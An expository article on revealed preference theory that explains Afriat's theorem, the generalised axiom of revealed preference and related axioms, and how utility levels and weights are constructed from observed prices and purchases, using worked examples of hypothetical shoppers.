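# Reconstructing a utility or cost function from observed choices: Afriat's theorem and what it licenses

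## The problem of finding a utility function behind a list of choices

In economics, revealed preference theory infers what people might prefer from what they choose. Its best-known result about finite data is Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The theorem gives the exact condition under which a list of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function, and its proof builds such a function from the prices and quantities on the list.

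Textbooks usually start with a consumer who has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible purchase a number, and work out what that consumer will buy at given prices. In the reverse problem, an observer has only the consumer's receipts and must determine whether a single utility function could account for every purchase. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, stress that the preference behind the purchases has to be stable, meaning that it is the same for each one. Otherwise, the observer could invent a new utility function for each purchase and explain anything.

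### Two shoppers and the terms

Suppose Ann and Ben each buy apples and bread in two different weeks. The pair (4, 2) means four apples and two loaves.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Bought | Spent | Cost that week of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, week 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| Ann, week 2 | 1 | 2 | (4, 2) | 8 | 6 |
| Ben, week 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 3) | 7 | 5 |
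| Ben, week 2 | 2 | 1 | (3, 1) | 7 | 5 |

Each row is an *observation*, which records the prices the shopper faced and the bundle they chose. A *bundle* is a list of quantities, one for each good, and the quantities need not be whole numbers. The *budget set* of an observation contains every bundle the shopper could have afforded at those prices. Receipts show spending rather than income, so economists take the amount spent as the limit. If observation i has prices p_i and chosen bundle x_i, the amount spent is p_i·x_i (each price times its quantity, added up), and the budget set contains every bundle y with p_i·y ≤ p_i·x_i. Ann's budget set in the first week contains every combination of apples and bread costing 4 or less.

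A *preference relation* ranks bundles. It must be complete, so that of any two bundles one is at least as good as the other, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A *utility function* ranks bundles by giving each one a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. Some preference relations can't be represented this way. For example, someone who always wants more apples, and looks at bread only to break ties, has a complete and transitive ranking of all bundles that no utility function can reproduce. Requiring a utility function is therefore stricter than requiring a preference relation, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, although the difference does not matter with finitely many purchases.

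A utility function *rationalises* the data if every chosen bundle has the highest utility in its budget set, ties allowed. One such function for Ann is the quantity of apples times the quantity of bread. In week 1 she had 4 to spend at equal prices and bought (2, 2), which has a utility of 4, the highest she could afford. In week 2 she bought (4, 2), which has a utility of 8, again the highest she could afford.

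Utility here is ordinal, so the numbers do not show that Ann was twice as well off in week 2. Samuelson (1970) describes utility in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, as a matter of better or worse, with no number for how much. The square root of apples times bread gives her two bundles 2 and about 2.8, where the product gave them 4 and 8, but it ranks every pair of bundles in the same order. The two functions predict the same purchases, so her purchases are not evidence for one over the other.

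Four properties of utility functions come up throughout the theory.

- *Monotone*: more of every good raises utility, and more of a single good never lowers it.
- *Continuous*: there are no jumps, so a small enough change in the bundle makes only a small change in utility. A shopper who counts only complete loaves has a utility function that jumps at each whole number.
- *Concave*: the value at a mixture of two bundles is at least the same mixture of their values. Halfway between (0, 0) and (4, 4) lies (2, 2). Apples times bread gives the end points 0 and 16, which average 8, but gives the midpoint only 4, so the function is not concave. Its square root is.
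- *Locally non-satiated*: arbitrarily close to every bundle there is another that is strictly preferred to it.

Two functions can give the same ranking even if only one of them is concave, so an observer who cares only about the ranking can choose a concave function where one exists. Polisson and Renou trace much of Afriat's result to this freedom.

Local non-satiation is a weaker condition than monotonicity. A shopper who likes apples and dislikes bread satisfies it, because slightly more apple is always an improvement. A shopper with one ideal basket violates it at that basket, because no change would improve it. A shopper who cares only about the number of complete loaves also violates it, because at two and a half loaves a tiny change makes no difference.

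### Why the question is empty without a further assumption

Ben bought mostly bread in the week when bread was expensive and mostly apples in the week when apples were expensive. Each time, the other week's bundle would have cost him 5 instead of 7. His choices look like a clear failure to maximise anything.

Yet a utility function that gives every bundle the value 7 rationalises Ben's purchases. Every bundle in every budget set ties for first place, so whatever Ben buys is among the best he could have bought. The same function works for Ann and for any other receipts, so, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, utility maximisation has no testable implications until the observer restricts the utility function in some way. Forbidding only constant functions would not help much. In *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, Reny (2014) mentions another trivial function, which gives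 the value 1 to every bundle the shopper chose and 0 to all the rest.

Local non-satiation excludes both the constant function, under which no bundle is better than any other, and Reny's function, under which no bundle is better than one with the value 1. In week 1, Ben could have bought (3, 1) with 2 left over. By local non-satiation, some bundle strictly better than (3, 1) is close enough to it to cost less than 7. Ben chose (1, 3) instead, so (1, 3) is at least as good as that bundle and therefore strictly better than (3, 1). The same reasoning about week 2 makes (3, 1) strictly better than (1, 3). No ranking can satisfy both, so no locally non-satiated utility function rationalises Ben's choices.

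Ann's choices do not conflict. In week 2 she bought (4, 2) when she could have bought her week 1 bundle, (2, 2), for less, so (4, 2) ranks higher. She could not afford (4, 2) in week 1, so buying (2, 2) then does not count against that ranking.

Local non-satiation also justifies treating spending as income. A shopper who maximises a locally non-satiated utility function spends the whole budget, because with any money left over the shopper could afford a slightly better bundle.

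Reny gets the same effect with a slightly weaker assumption, which he builds into the definition of "rationalise": a bundle that costs strictly less than the chosen one must have strictly lower utility. On either version, data like Ben's show only that at least one of several assumptions is false. He may not be maximising a utility function, his tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or he may be indifferent over whole regions of bundles and have picked from them at random. Two receipts are not enough to tell which. For food and most household spending, the third explanation seems the least likely, which is presumably why economists have been comfortable with the assumption.

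### From the weak axiom to the strong axiom

The worry that utility maximisation is an empty hypothesis is older than revealed preference theory. By Samuelson's account, utility theory before the mid-1930s was close to a sterile tautology. Austrian economists held that people act to maximise their satisfaction. When asked what satisfaction was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson remarked that cancelling utility from both sides leaves only "people do what they do". He wanted to know which facts about prices and quantities could refute the hypothesis.

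The answer came to Samuelson in a classroom argument with Gottfried Haberler, one of his teachers. Haberler objected to his assumption about the shape of indifference curves, the curves that join bundles a consumer ranks equally. Samuelson replied that if the curves bent the other way, the index numbers in Haberler's doctoral thesis were no good. On reflection, he saw that this gave him a test based on two observations. The first ratio is the cost of the second bundle divided by the cost of the first, both at the first prices. The second ratio is the cost of the first bundle divided by the cost of the second, both at the second prices. If both ratios are below 1, as they are for Ben at 5/7 each, the consumer cannot have been maximising ordinal utility.

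In 1938 Samuelson published what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a consumer chose x when a different bundle y was affordable, they never choose y when x is affordable. The axiom compares choices only in pairs, which is enough when there are two goods. With three or more, a consumer can choose x over y, y over z and z over x without any two of these choices contradicting each other. Samuelson conjectured that an axiom ruling out such longer chains would be enough for any number of goods, but he could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left the conjecture out of the published version. Hendrik Houthakker formulated this as the strong axiom in 1950 and proved the conjecture.

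### A whole demand function or a finite list

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson and Houthakker assumed the observer can see the consumer's entire demand function, not just a list of purchases. This function gives what the consumer would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Recovering a utility function from it is called the integrability problem. Samuelson traces the problem back through Vilfredo Pareto and Irving Fisher's 1892 thesis to the little-known work of Giovanni Antonelli. He recalls that in the 1930s even John Hicks and Roy Allen, who worked closely together, seemed to disagree about it.

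The name comes from calculus. The least-expenditure function gives the least amount of money needed to reach a fixed level of utility at each set of prices. If the cheapest way to reach that level includes three loaves and the price of a loaf goes up by a penny, the least amount goes up by about three pennies. The quantities bought are therefore the slopes of the function, and the observer who knows demand everywhere has to integrate them to recover it. The observer can then work out which bundles reach each utility level.

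A set of slopes belongs to a function only if the cross effects match. When the consumer gets just enough extra money to stay at the same utility, the effect of the bread price on apples bought must equal the effect of the apple price on bread bought. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry. Its meaning for behaviour is hard to see, but Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, clarified it by proving it equivalent to a condition that rules out cycles of a continuous kind. They also proved that this condition does not imply even the weak axiom, so symmetry alone is not enough for a utility function. The standard result adds other requirements, including that a consumer compensated in the same way must not buy more of a good because its price has risen.

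None of this applies directly to a finite list of purchases, because a finite list has no slopes. One could instead choose a formula for demand, fit it to the data and examine the fitted formula, but the choice of formula may determine in advance whether a utility function exists. The popular Cobb–Douglas system has the consumer spend a fixed share of the budget on each good, and as long as the fitted shares are positive and add up to one, the fitted demand always comes from some utility function. Ben spent one seventh of his money on apples in week 1 and six sevenths in week 2. Averaging gives him a fixed share of one half for each good, which is the demand produced by the utility function apples times bread, the same function that fits Ann perfectly. The inconsistency in his purchases is then counted as fitting error.

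Afriat worked with the finite list itself. His paper *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964) first circulated as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale and appeared in a journal three years later. His theorem applies to any finite list of observations with positive prices. If any locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the list, then a continuous, monotone and concave one does too. Such a function exists exactly when the purchases contain no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict. This condition slightly relaxes Houthakker's axiom by allowing ties.

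Afriat called the condition cyclical consistency, and his proof was intricate. Erwin Diewert simplified the result in 1973 and related it to linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In 1982 Hal Varian gave the condition its present name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and a fast algorithm for checking it. He promoted the approach for studying demand without choosing a formula first. Demuynck and Hjertstrand credit Diewert and Varian with making Afriat's argument more transparent and giving complete proofs.

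Reny proved that GARP is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to explain infinite data, including a whole demand function, just as it is for finite data. With infinite data, however, the utility function may have to be discontinuous or non-concave. The result also implies that if a demand function does not come from utility maximisation, some finite set of purchases is enough to show this.

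The method can also recover a cost function when utility is already known. An experimenter who pays subjects known sums may take the utility of each option as given and want to know how much effort or attention each option takes. If the choices pass a corresponding test, inequalities of the same form as Afriat's yield the cost function.

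## From choices to a testable condition: revealed preference without cycles

Ann and Ben had only two receipts each, so it was easy to see that Ann's purchases were consistent and Ben's were not. Checking fifty purchases requires a mechanical rule, which economists build from two relations between bundles.

A bundle x is *revealed preferred* to a bundle y if the shopper chose x when y cost no more, and *strictly revealed preferred* if y cost less. In symbols, x_i is revealed preferred to x_j if p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i, and strictly if p_i·x_j < p_i·x_i. Both definitions use only observed prices and choices, so the observer can apply them without assuming anything about what the shopper wants.

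### The revealed preference matrix and GARP

A third shopper, Cara, leaves three receipts.

| Observation | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Bought | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | (3, 3) | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (4, 1) | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | (1, 3) | 5 |

In observation 1 she spent 18, when (4, 1) would have cost 15 and (1, 3) would have cost 12. Her choice of (3, 3) is therefore strictly revealed preferred to both. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, arrange such comparisons in a square table, the revealed preference matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is a_ij = p_i·(x_j − x_i), the extra cost of bundle j over bundle i at the prices of observation i. Cara's matrix is:

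| | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Observation 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Observation 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A negative entry means that the bundle bought in that row is strictly revealed preferred to the bundle in that column. A zero means that it is revealed preferred, but not strictly. A positive entry means that the column's bundle cost more than the shopper spent, so the choice is no evidence of how the shopper ranks the two.

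GARP forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. In the matrix, a cycle runs from observation i to j, from j to k and so on back to i, through the entries a_ij, a_jk and so on. If none of these entries is positive, GARP requires all of them to be zero. Cara's choices satisfy GARP because all the off-diagonal entries in rows 2 and 3 are positive. No path therefore leads out of observation 2 or 3, and no cycle can form.

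The test depends only on the signs of the entries. If the first receipt were in pence instead of pounds, every entry in the first row would be multiplied by 100 and Cara would still pass. The sum of the entries around a loop doesn't matter either. The entries a_13 and a_31 sum to −2, but a_31 is positive, so (1, 3) is not revealed preferred to (3, 3) and the loop is not a cycle of revealed preferences. The sizes of the entries matter only in the Afriat inequalities, which economists solve to find utility numbers.

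*A revealed preference test for weakly separable preferences* (Quah, 2013) gives an equivalent condition that may be easier to picture. GARP holds exactly when you can rank all the observed bundles from best to worst, ties allowed, without contradicting any revealed preference. For Cara, any ranking with (3, 3) alone at the top works.

### Why a locally non-satiated shopper satisfies GARP

Suppose that a locally non-satiated utility function U rationalises the data. The proof that GARP holds has three steps, and each uses different assumptions.

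1. *If x_i is revealed preferred to x_j, then U(x_i) ≥ U(x_j).* Bundle x_j cost no more than x_i, so it was in the budget set of observation i. The shopper chose the best bundle in that set, so x_j can't be better. This step uses only the optimality of the choice.

2. *If x_i is strictly revealed preferred to x_j, then U(x_i) > U(x_j).* Buying x_j would have left some money over, say an amount m. The cost of a bundle changes continuously with its quantities: if each quantity rises by less than m divided by the sum of the prices, the cost rises by less than m. All bundles close enough to x_j were therefore affordable too. By local non-satiation, at least one of these neighbours, z, has U(z) > U(x_j). The shopper could have bought z and chose x_i, so U(x_i) ≥ U(z) > U(x_j).

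3. *No cycle contains a strict revealed preference.* Around a cycle x_1, x_2, …, x_k and back to x_1, step 1 gives U(x_1) ≥ U(x_2) ≥ … ≥ U(x_k) ≥ U(x_1). If one of the revealed preferences is strict, step 2 turns that inequality into a strict one, and U(x_1) would have to be greater than itself. This step relies on the same function U applying to every observation.

Cara's receipts illustrate step 2. In observation 1, buying (4, 1) would have left her with 3, and an apple and a loaf together cost 6. She could have added nearly half an apple and nearly half a loaf without going over 18. If her utility function is locally non-satiated, some bundle within that range gives her more utility than (4, 1).

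Step 2 relies on the continuity of the budget, but U itself may have jumps. More importantly, the better bundle must be local, because one farther away might cost more than the shopper has. Without step 2, a cycle would show only that all the bundles on it have the same utility.

The proof shows that GARP is necessary. Afriat's harder result is that it is also sufficient.

### Satiation

The constant utility function from the previous section rationalises anything, but nobody would use it to describe a real shopper. A more reasonable function can have the same effect. Dan buys 4 apples and 1 loaf, (4, 1), when an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1. He buys 1 apple and 4 loaves, (1, 4), when an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2. Each time he spends 9, when the other bundle would have cost 6. His matrix has rows (0, −3) and (−3, 0), so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other and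 GARP fails.

Now suppose that Dan wants one apple and one loaf and has no use for more. His utility function is

U(apples, loaves) = min(apples, 1) + min(loaves, 1).

This function is continuous and concave, and more food never makes Dan worse off. Its maximum is 2, which both of his purchases reach, so no bundle in either budget set is better than the one he bought. U therefore rationalises data that violate GARP.

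The proof fails at the step that requires a bundle near (1, 4) that is better than it. When Dan bought (4, 1), he could have bought (1, 4) and had 3 left over, so he could also have afforded every bundle near (1, 4). But none of them is better than (1, 4), because Dan already has all the apples and bread he wants.

The same construction works for any list in which every purchase contains some of each good. If utility stops rising in each good at the smallest amount the shopper ever bought, every purchase reaches the maximum. Requiring utility to be continuous and concave would not exclude this explanation, so an observer who allows satiation can't refute utility maximisation with such data. GARP therefore tests utility maximisation and non-satiation together. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, likewise note that GARP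 follows from rationalisation only under a condition like non-satiation.

Dan's violation of GARP also depends on waste. He spent 9 each time, though one apple and one loaf would have cost 3 at either set of prices. Had he bought (1, 1) both times, his purchases would have satisfied GARP even though he was satiated.

### Goods that come in whole units

A shopper who always wants more can also violate GARP if the shop sells only whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper buys one apple and no bread when an apple costs 3 and a loaf costs 2, and one loaf and no apples when the prices are swapped. Each time she buys the item that costs 3 when she could have bought the other for 2, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

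Yet a utility function that counts items, apples plus loaves, rationalises her choices. With 3 to spend, she could buy at most one item, because an apple and a loaf together cost 5 and two of the cheaper item cost 4. She bought one item both times, which was the highest count she could afford.

Eve prefers more to less at every bundle, but the next better bundle requires another whole unit. Buying the cheaper item would have left her with 1, too little to buy anything. When quantities can vary continuously, leftover money always makes some slightly better bundle affordable.

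Some violations with whole units have no such excuse. Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, describe a shopper who buys (1, 2) at prices (3, 3) and (2, 0) at prices (6, 2). The second purchase cost 12. At those prices (1, 2) cost 10, and the remaining 2 would have bought one more unit of the second good. The shopper therefore ranks (2, 0) at least as high as (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2) for anyone who wants more of both goods. But the shopper chose (1, 2) in the first purchase, when (2, 0) was cheaper, so no utility function that rises with both goods can fit these choices. An experimenter who controls the prices may be able to arrange such budgets, so that a violation of GARP counts against rationality even with whole units.

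### Maximising utility and minimising cost

Any utility function that rationalises Eve's choices must give the apple and the loaf the same utility, because she chose each when the other was affordable. She therefore gets the most utility her budget allows, but she pays 3 for utility she could have had for 2. Her choices lack what Polisson and Quah call *cost efficiency*, which means that a shopper never pays more for a bundle when a cheaper one is at least as good.

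If goods are divisible and the shopper is locally non-satiated, every bundle cheaper than the chosen one is strictly worse, as step 2 of the proof shows, so a shopper who maximises utility is also cost-efficient. This can fail if goods come only in whole units or the shopper is satiated.

Cost minimisation alone does not imply GARP either. Polisson and Quah imagine a shopper for whom (1, 0) and (0, 2) have a utility of 3 and (0, 1) has a utility of 2. At prices (1, ½) the shopper buys (1, 0), and no cheaper bundle gives a utility of 3. At prices (1, 1) the shopper buys (0, 1), and no cheaper bundle gives a utility of 2, but (1, 0) costs the same and gives a utility of 3. These choices violate GARP because the shopper chose (1, 0) when (0, 1) was cheaper and (0, 1) when (1, 0) cost the same. To guarantee GARP, every purchase must both give the highest utility available for the money spent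 and be the cheapest way to reach that utility.

Polisson and Quah restore GARP by adding a single divisible good to the shopper's problem. Suppose Eve also buys petrol, in any quantity, at 2 a litre. If a loaf is as good to her as an apple, on the day the apple costs 3 and the loaf 2 she should buy the loaf and spend the difference on another half litre of petrol. A shopper who maximises utility over food and petrol will never buy the more expensive of two equally good baskets of food. If Eve still makes the same food choices when she can buy petrol, she is not maximising a utility function of this kind.

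The general argument assumes that overall utility depends on the whole-unit goods only through a sub-utility v, and that it strictly increases in both v and the quantity of the divisible good.

- If the alternative costs the same, it can't have a higher v, because the shopper could have swapped the baskets and kept the same amount of petrol.
- If the alternative is cheaper, it must have a strictly lower v, because otherwise the shopper could have swapped the baskets and bought more petrol.

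These are the conclusions of steps 1 and 2 with v in place of U, so GARP follows as before. The observer doesn't need to know the price of petrol or how much of it the shopper bought, and v can have any shape.

The argument requires the shopper to rank food baskets the same way however much petrol they have, a condition economists call *weak separability*. For household spending, I expect this to be more doubtful than the assumption that the shopper buys something divisible, since almost every household does.

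A laboratory task where subjects choose among whole tokens and cannot keep the change may have no divisible good. For such cases, Forges and Iehlé (2013), in *Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods*, keep the shopper's problem the same and change the axiom. Their discrete axiom of revealed preference is necessary and sufficient for a well-behaved utility function when every good is indivisible.

### Checking every cycle without listing them

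Testing GARP directly from its definition requires checking every possible cycle of observations. Three observations allow 5 cycles, but ten allow more than 1.1 million. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) gave an algorithm that tests whether data are consistent with utility maximisation without checking each cycle.

1. Make a table with a 1 in row i and column j if x_i is revealed preferred to x_j, and a 0 otherwise.
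2. Take each observation k in turn. Wherever there is a 1 for i to k and a 1 for k to j, enter a 1 for i to j. Once every observation has had its turn as k, the table has a 1 wherever a chain of revealed preferences, however long, leads from i to j. Mathematicians call this table the *transitive closure* of the original one.
3. For every 1 in row i and column j, check whether a_ji is negative. If it is for any pair, GARP fails. Otherwise it holds.

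The last step finds every violation because every forbidden cycle contains a strict revealed preference, say of x_j over x_i, and the rest of the cycle is a chain of revealed preferences from x_i back to x_j.

An example with three goods, which Aguiar and colleagues take from Hans Keiding and Mich Tvede, shows why the second step is necessary.

| Observation | Prices | Bought | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
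|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 5) | (4, 1, 1) | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| 3 | (1, 5, 4) | (1, 1, 4) | 13 | 25 | 22 |

Bundle 1 is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 2, bundle 2 to bundle 3, and bundle 3 to bundle 1. No two of these choices contradict each other. For instance, bundle 2 was cheaper when the shopper chose bundle 1, but bundle 1 was too expensive when the shopper chose bundle 2. In the second step, the algorithm links bundle 1 to bundle 3 through bundle 2. In the third step, a_31 is 13 − 22 = −9, so GARP fails.

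The second step checks every combination of i, j and k, so its running time grows with the cube of the number of observations. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma give a test whose running time grows with the square. They put two observations in the same group if chains of revealed preferences lead from each to the other. Every cycle lies within one group, and every revealed preference within a group is part of some cycle. GARP therefore fails exactly when a group contains a strict revealed preference.

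Either algorithm gives only a yes or a no, which is why economists also use indices of how badly a list fails.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP) covers only pairs of bundles, while Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) covers cycles of any length, as GARP does. Unlike GARP, both forbid a cycle among different bundles even if none of the revealed preferences in it is strict.

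Suppose a shopper with 4 to spend buys 1 apple and 3 loaves of bread one day, then 3 apples and 1 loaf the next, with both goods priced at 1 on both days. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so the purchases violate WARP and SARP. But someone who finds apples and bread interchangeable could make these purchases, and GARP allows them because neither revealed preference is strict. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that SARP is the exact condition for a well-behaved utility function with a single best bundle in every budget set. GARP allows several bundles to tie for best.

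The pairwise version of GARP, the weak generalised axiom (WGARP), forbids only two-bundle cycles with at least one strict revealed preference. Some economists, including Dziewulski and colleagues, call this version WARP, so the meaning of WARP varies between papers. The two examples distinguish all four axioms.

| Axiom | Cycles it covers | Allows ties | (1, 3) and (3, 1) at equal prices | Three-good example |
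|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | Two bundles | No | Fails | Passes |
| WGARP | Two bundles | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| SARP | Any length | No | Fails | Fails |
| GARP | Any length | Yes | Passes | Fails |

Rose proved in 1958 that WARP implies SARP when there are only two goods. *A simplified test for preference rationality of two-commodity choice* (Banerjee and Murphy, 2006) gives a simpler test for GARP in the same case. For Cara, it is enough to compare the two purchases in each of her three pairs.

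Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, trace the result to the geometry of prices. They divide the prices in each observation by the amount spent, so that every budget becomes 1. With two goods, each observation's scaled prices are a point in the plane. If one of any three such points is at least as high as another in both prices, those two are ordered. Otherwise the three points run from upper left to lower right, and the middle one lies on, below or above the line between the outer two. In every case, one of the three price pairs is at most, or at least, some weighted average of the other two.

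This is enough to shorten a cycle of three. Suppose x_1 is revealed preferred to x_2, x_2 to x_3, and x_3 to x_1, and label the observations so that the scaled prices p_1 compare with a mixture of p_2 and p_3.

- *If p_1 is at most the mixture*, consider the cost of x_3. It is at most 1 at prices p_2, because x_2 is revealed preferred to x_3, and exactly 1 at prices p_3. It is therefore at most 1 at the mixture, and also at p_1. So x_1 is revealed preferred to x_3, while x_3 is revealed preferred to x_1.
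- *If p_1 is at least the mixture*, consider the cost of x_2. It is at most 1 at prices p_1, and so at most 1 at the mixture. Since it is exactly 1 at p_2, it can't be more than 1 at p_3 if p_3 has any weight in the mixture. So x_3 is revealed preferred to x_2, while x_2 is revealed preferred to x_3. If p_3 has no weight, p_1 is at least p_2, which makes x_1 affordable at p_2 and gives a cycle between x_1 and x_2.

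Either way, two of the bundles already violate WARP. For longer cycles, Cherchye and colleagues take the shortest cycle and show that it can't contain more than two bundles.

With three goods, the prices need not line up in this way. In the three-good example, each observation has the highest price for one good, so its prices cannot all be at or below a mixture of the other two observations' prices. Each also has the lowest price for another good, so its prices cannot all be at or above such a mixture. This allows a cycle of three observations in which no two contradict each other.

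Whether the longer cycles matter in practice depends on the prices, and an observer can check this before looking at what anyone bought. Cherchye and colleagues examined Spanish survey data on 1,585 households, each with eight observations of 15 goods. Given the prices and spending levels for 69.34% of the households, no choice of bundles could violate SARP without also violating WARP. For the remaining households, a test that compares only pairs could miss a violation. Aguiar and colleagues cite survey and experimental evidence that people violate GARP more often than its pairwise version, so some real choices pass every pairwise comparison even though no locally non-satiated utility function can explain them.

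## Solving for utility levels and weights

The hard part of Afriat's theorem is proving that some utility function rationalises every list that satisfies GARP. The main step is to find two numbers for each observation, a utility level u_i for the bundle and a positive weight λ_i, that satisfy the *Afriat inequalities*:

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i a_ij for all i and j.

Here a_ij is the cost of bundle j minus the cost of bundle i, both at the prices of observation i. An observer who has these numbers can use a short formula to construct a utility function.

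The receipts fix every a_ij, so the inequalities are linear in the unknowns. With n observations there are 2n unknowns and n(n − 1) inequalities, leaving out the trivial cases where i = j. Cara's three receipts give six unknowns and six inequalities. Her bundles were (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 3), and the rows of her revealed preference matrix are (0, −3, −6), (3, 0, 1) and (4, 4, 0).

### The inequalities as first-order conditions

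The inequalities are easiest to understand for a shopper with a concave and differentiable utility function U. At the best affordable bundle, a little more money must add the same utility whichever purchased good it is spent on, or the shopper could gain by moving money between them. This common amount is λ_i, the marginal utility of money in observation i. The first-order conditions for an optimum are therefore that a good's marginal utility equals λ_i times its price if the shopper buys it, and is at most that much if the shopper does not.

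A concave function never rises above its tangent, so U(x_j) is at most U(x_i) plus the marginal utilities at x_i times the changes in quantity. Replacing each marginal utility with λ_i times the price changes nothing for purchased goods. The quantity of any other good can only rise from zero, so the replacement cannot lower the right-hand side. This gives the Afriat inequality, U(x_j) ≤ U(x_i) + λ_i a_ij. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) accordingly describes solving the inequalities as fitting the data to the first-order conditions.

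Ann's purchases maximise the square root of the product of apples and bread. Her bundles have utilities of 2 in week 1 and about 2.83 in week 2, and her marginal utility of money was 0.5 in week 1 and about 0.354 in week 2. At week 1 prices, the week 2 bundle would have cost 2 more than the one she bought, and 2.83 is less than 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. At week 2 prices, the week 1 bundle would have cost 2 less, and 2 is less than 2.83 − 0.354 × 2, which is about 2.12.

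*Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting* (2026) applies the same derivation to people who divide their money into separate accounts, such as one for food and one for holidays. Each account has its own weight in each observation, because an extra pound may be worth more in one account than in another.

As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out, a solution is never unique. The inequalities involve only differences between levels, so adding the same constant to every level preserves them. Multiplying all the levels and weights by the same positive number also preserves them. An observer can therefore set u_1 = 0 and λ_1 = 1 without loss of generality. The weights also depend on the unit of currency. If Cara's first receipt were in pence, its weight would be 100 times smaller.

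This derivation assumes a concave utility function, but the observer has only prices and purchases that satisfy GARP. An existence proof must construct the utility levels and weights from those data alone.

### Adding one observation at a time

Fostel and colleagues give a simple proof for the case where no off-diagonal entry is zero. It starts by finding an observation whose bundle is not revealed preferred to any other, so every off-diagonal entry in its row is positive. Such an observation must exist because, if every row had a negative entry, you could go from row i to some row j with a_ij negative, from row j to some row k with a_jk negative, and so on. With finitely many observations, you would eventually return to a row you had already visited, completing a cycle of strict revealed preferences and violating GARP.

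We number this observation n and suppose that the other n − 1 observations already have levels and weights that satisfy their inequalities. Adding observation n then takes two steps.

1. *Set its level low enough.* The other observations require u_n ≤ u_i + λ_i a_in for every i. Choose u_n no higher than the smallest of these bounds.
2. *Set its weight high enough.* The new observation requires u_j ≤ u_n + λ_n a_nj for every j. Each a_nj is positive, so a large enough λ_n satisfies all of these inequalities.

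A single observation has no inequalities to satisfy, so the observer can start with one and add the rest in turn.

For Cara, we start with u_1 = 0 and λ_1 = 1. Then u_2 can be at most 0 − 3 = −3. With u_2 = −3, the inequality 0 ≤ −3 + 3λ_2 requires λ_2 ≥ 1, so we choose λ_2 = 1. Next, u_3 can be at most −6, the smaller of 0 − 6 and −3 + 1. With u_3 = −6, the inequality 0 ≤ −6 + 4λ_3 requires λ_3 ≥ 1.5, so we choose λ_3 = 1.5, which also satisfies −3 ≤ −6 + 4λ_3. The levels are (0, −3, −6) and the weights are (1, 1, 1.5).

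The order of the two steps matters. Lowering the new level makes the second group of inequalities harder to satisfy, but we can always satisfy them by raising the weight λ_n. Doing so does not affect the first group, because λ_n does not appear in it.

### When an entry is zero

If a_nj is zero, the second step fails because the inequality becomes u_j ≤ u_n, which no choice of weight can affect. Afriat's original proof is correct only when there are no such zeros. Varian's and Diewert's proofs handle them, but according to Fostel and colleagues, these proofs use complex inductions that may have to add several observations at once.

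Suppose that a loaf had cost Cara 3 instead of 1 in observation 3. She would have spent 11 on (1, 3), and (4, 1) would also have cost 11, so row 3 would be (4, 0, 0). The first two observations can keep their levels of 0 and −3. Observation 1 then requires u_3 ≤ −6, but the zero in the second entry of row 3 requires u_3 to be at least u_2, which is −3, so no value of u_3 satisfies both.

The mistake was to choose u_2 before taking the zero into account. Since u_2 can be no higher than u_3, any upper bound on u_3 is also an upper bound on u_2. Fostel and colleagues build these extra bounds into a modified matrix before solving the smaller problem. For each pair of the first n − 1 observations, they define

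a′_ij = a_ij if a_nj > 0, and a′_ij = min(a_ij, a_in) if a_nj = 0.

In the altered example, a′_12 is −6, the smaller of −3 and −6. Solving for the first two observations with this value gives u_2 = −6 and λ_2 = 2. Observation 3 can now have a weight of 1.5 and a level of −6, which satisfies the inequality that contains the zero.

For this to work in general, the modified matrix must also satisfy GARP. If it contained a forbidden cycle, any changed entry in that cycle, say from p to q, would equal a_pn, and a_nq would be zero. Replacing each such step with a step from p to n and another from n to q would give a forbidden cycle in the original matrix. The original matrix has no such cycle, so the modified matrix has none either. The smaller problem therefore has a solution, and its levels satisfy the original inequalities because no a′_ij exceeds a_ij.

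The new level must then exactly equal the smallest value of u_i + λ_i a_in. Wherever a_nj is zero, the modified inequalities ensure that u_j is at most this minimum. The remaining entries in row n are positive, so a large enough weight satisfies their inequalities, as before.

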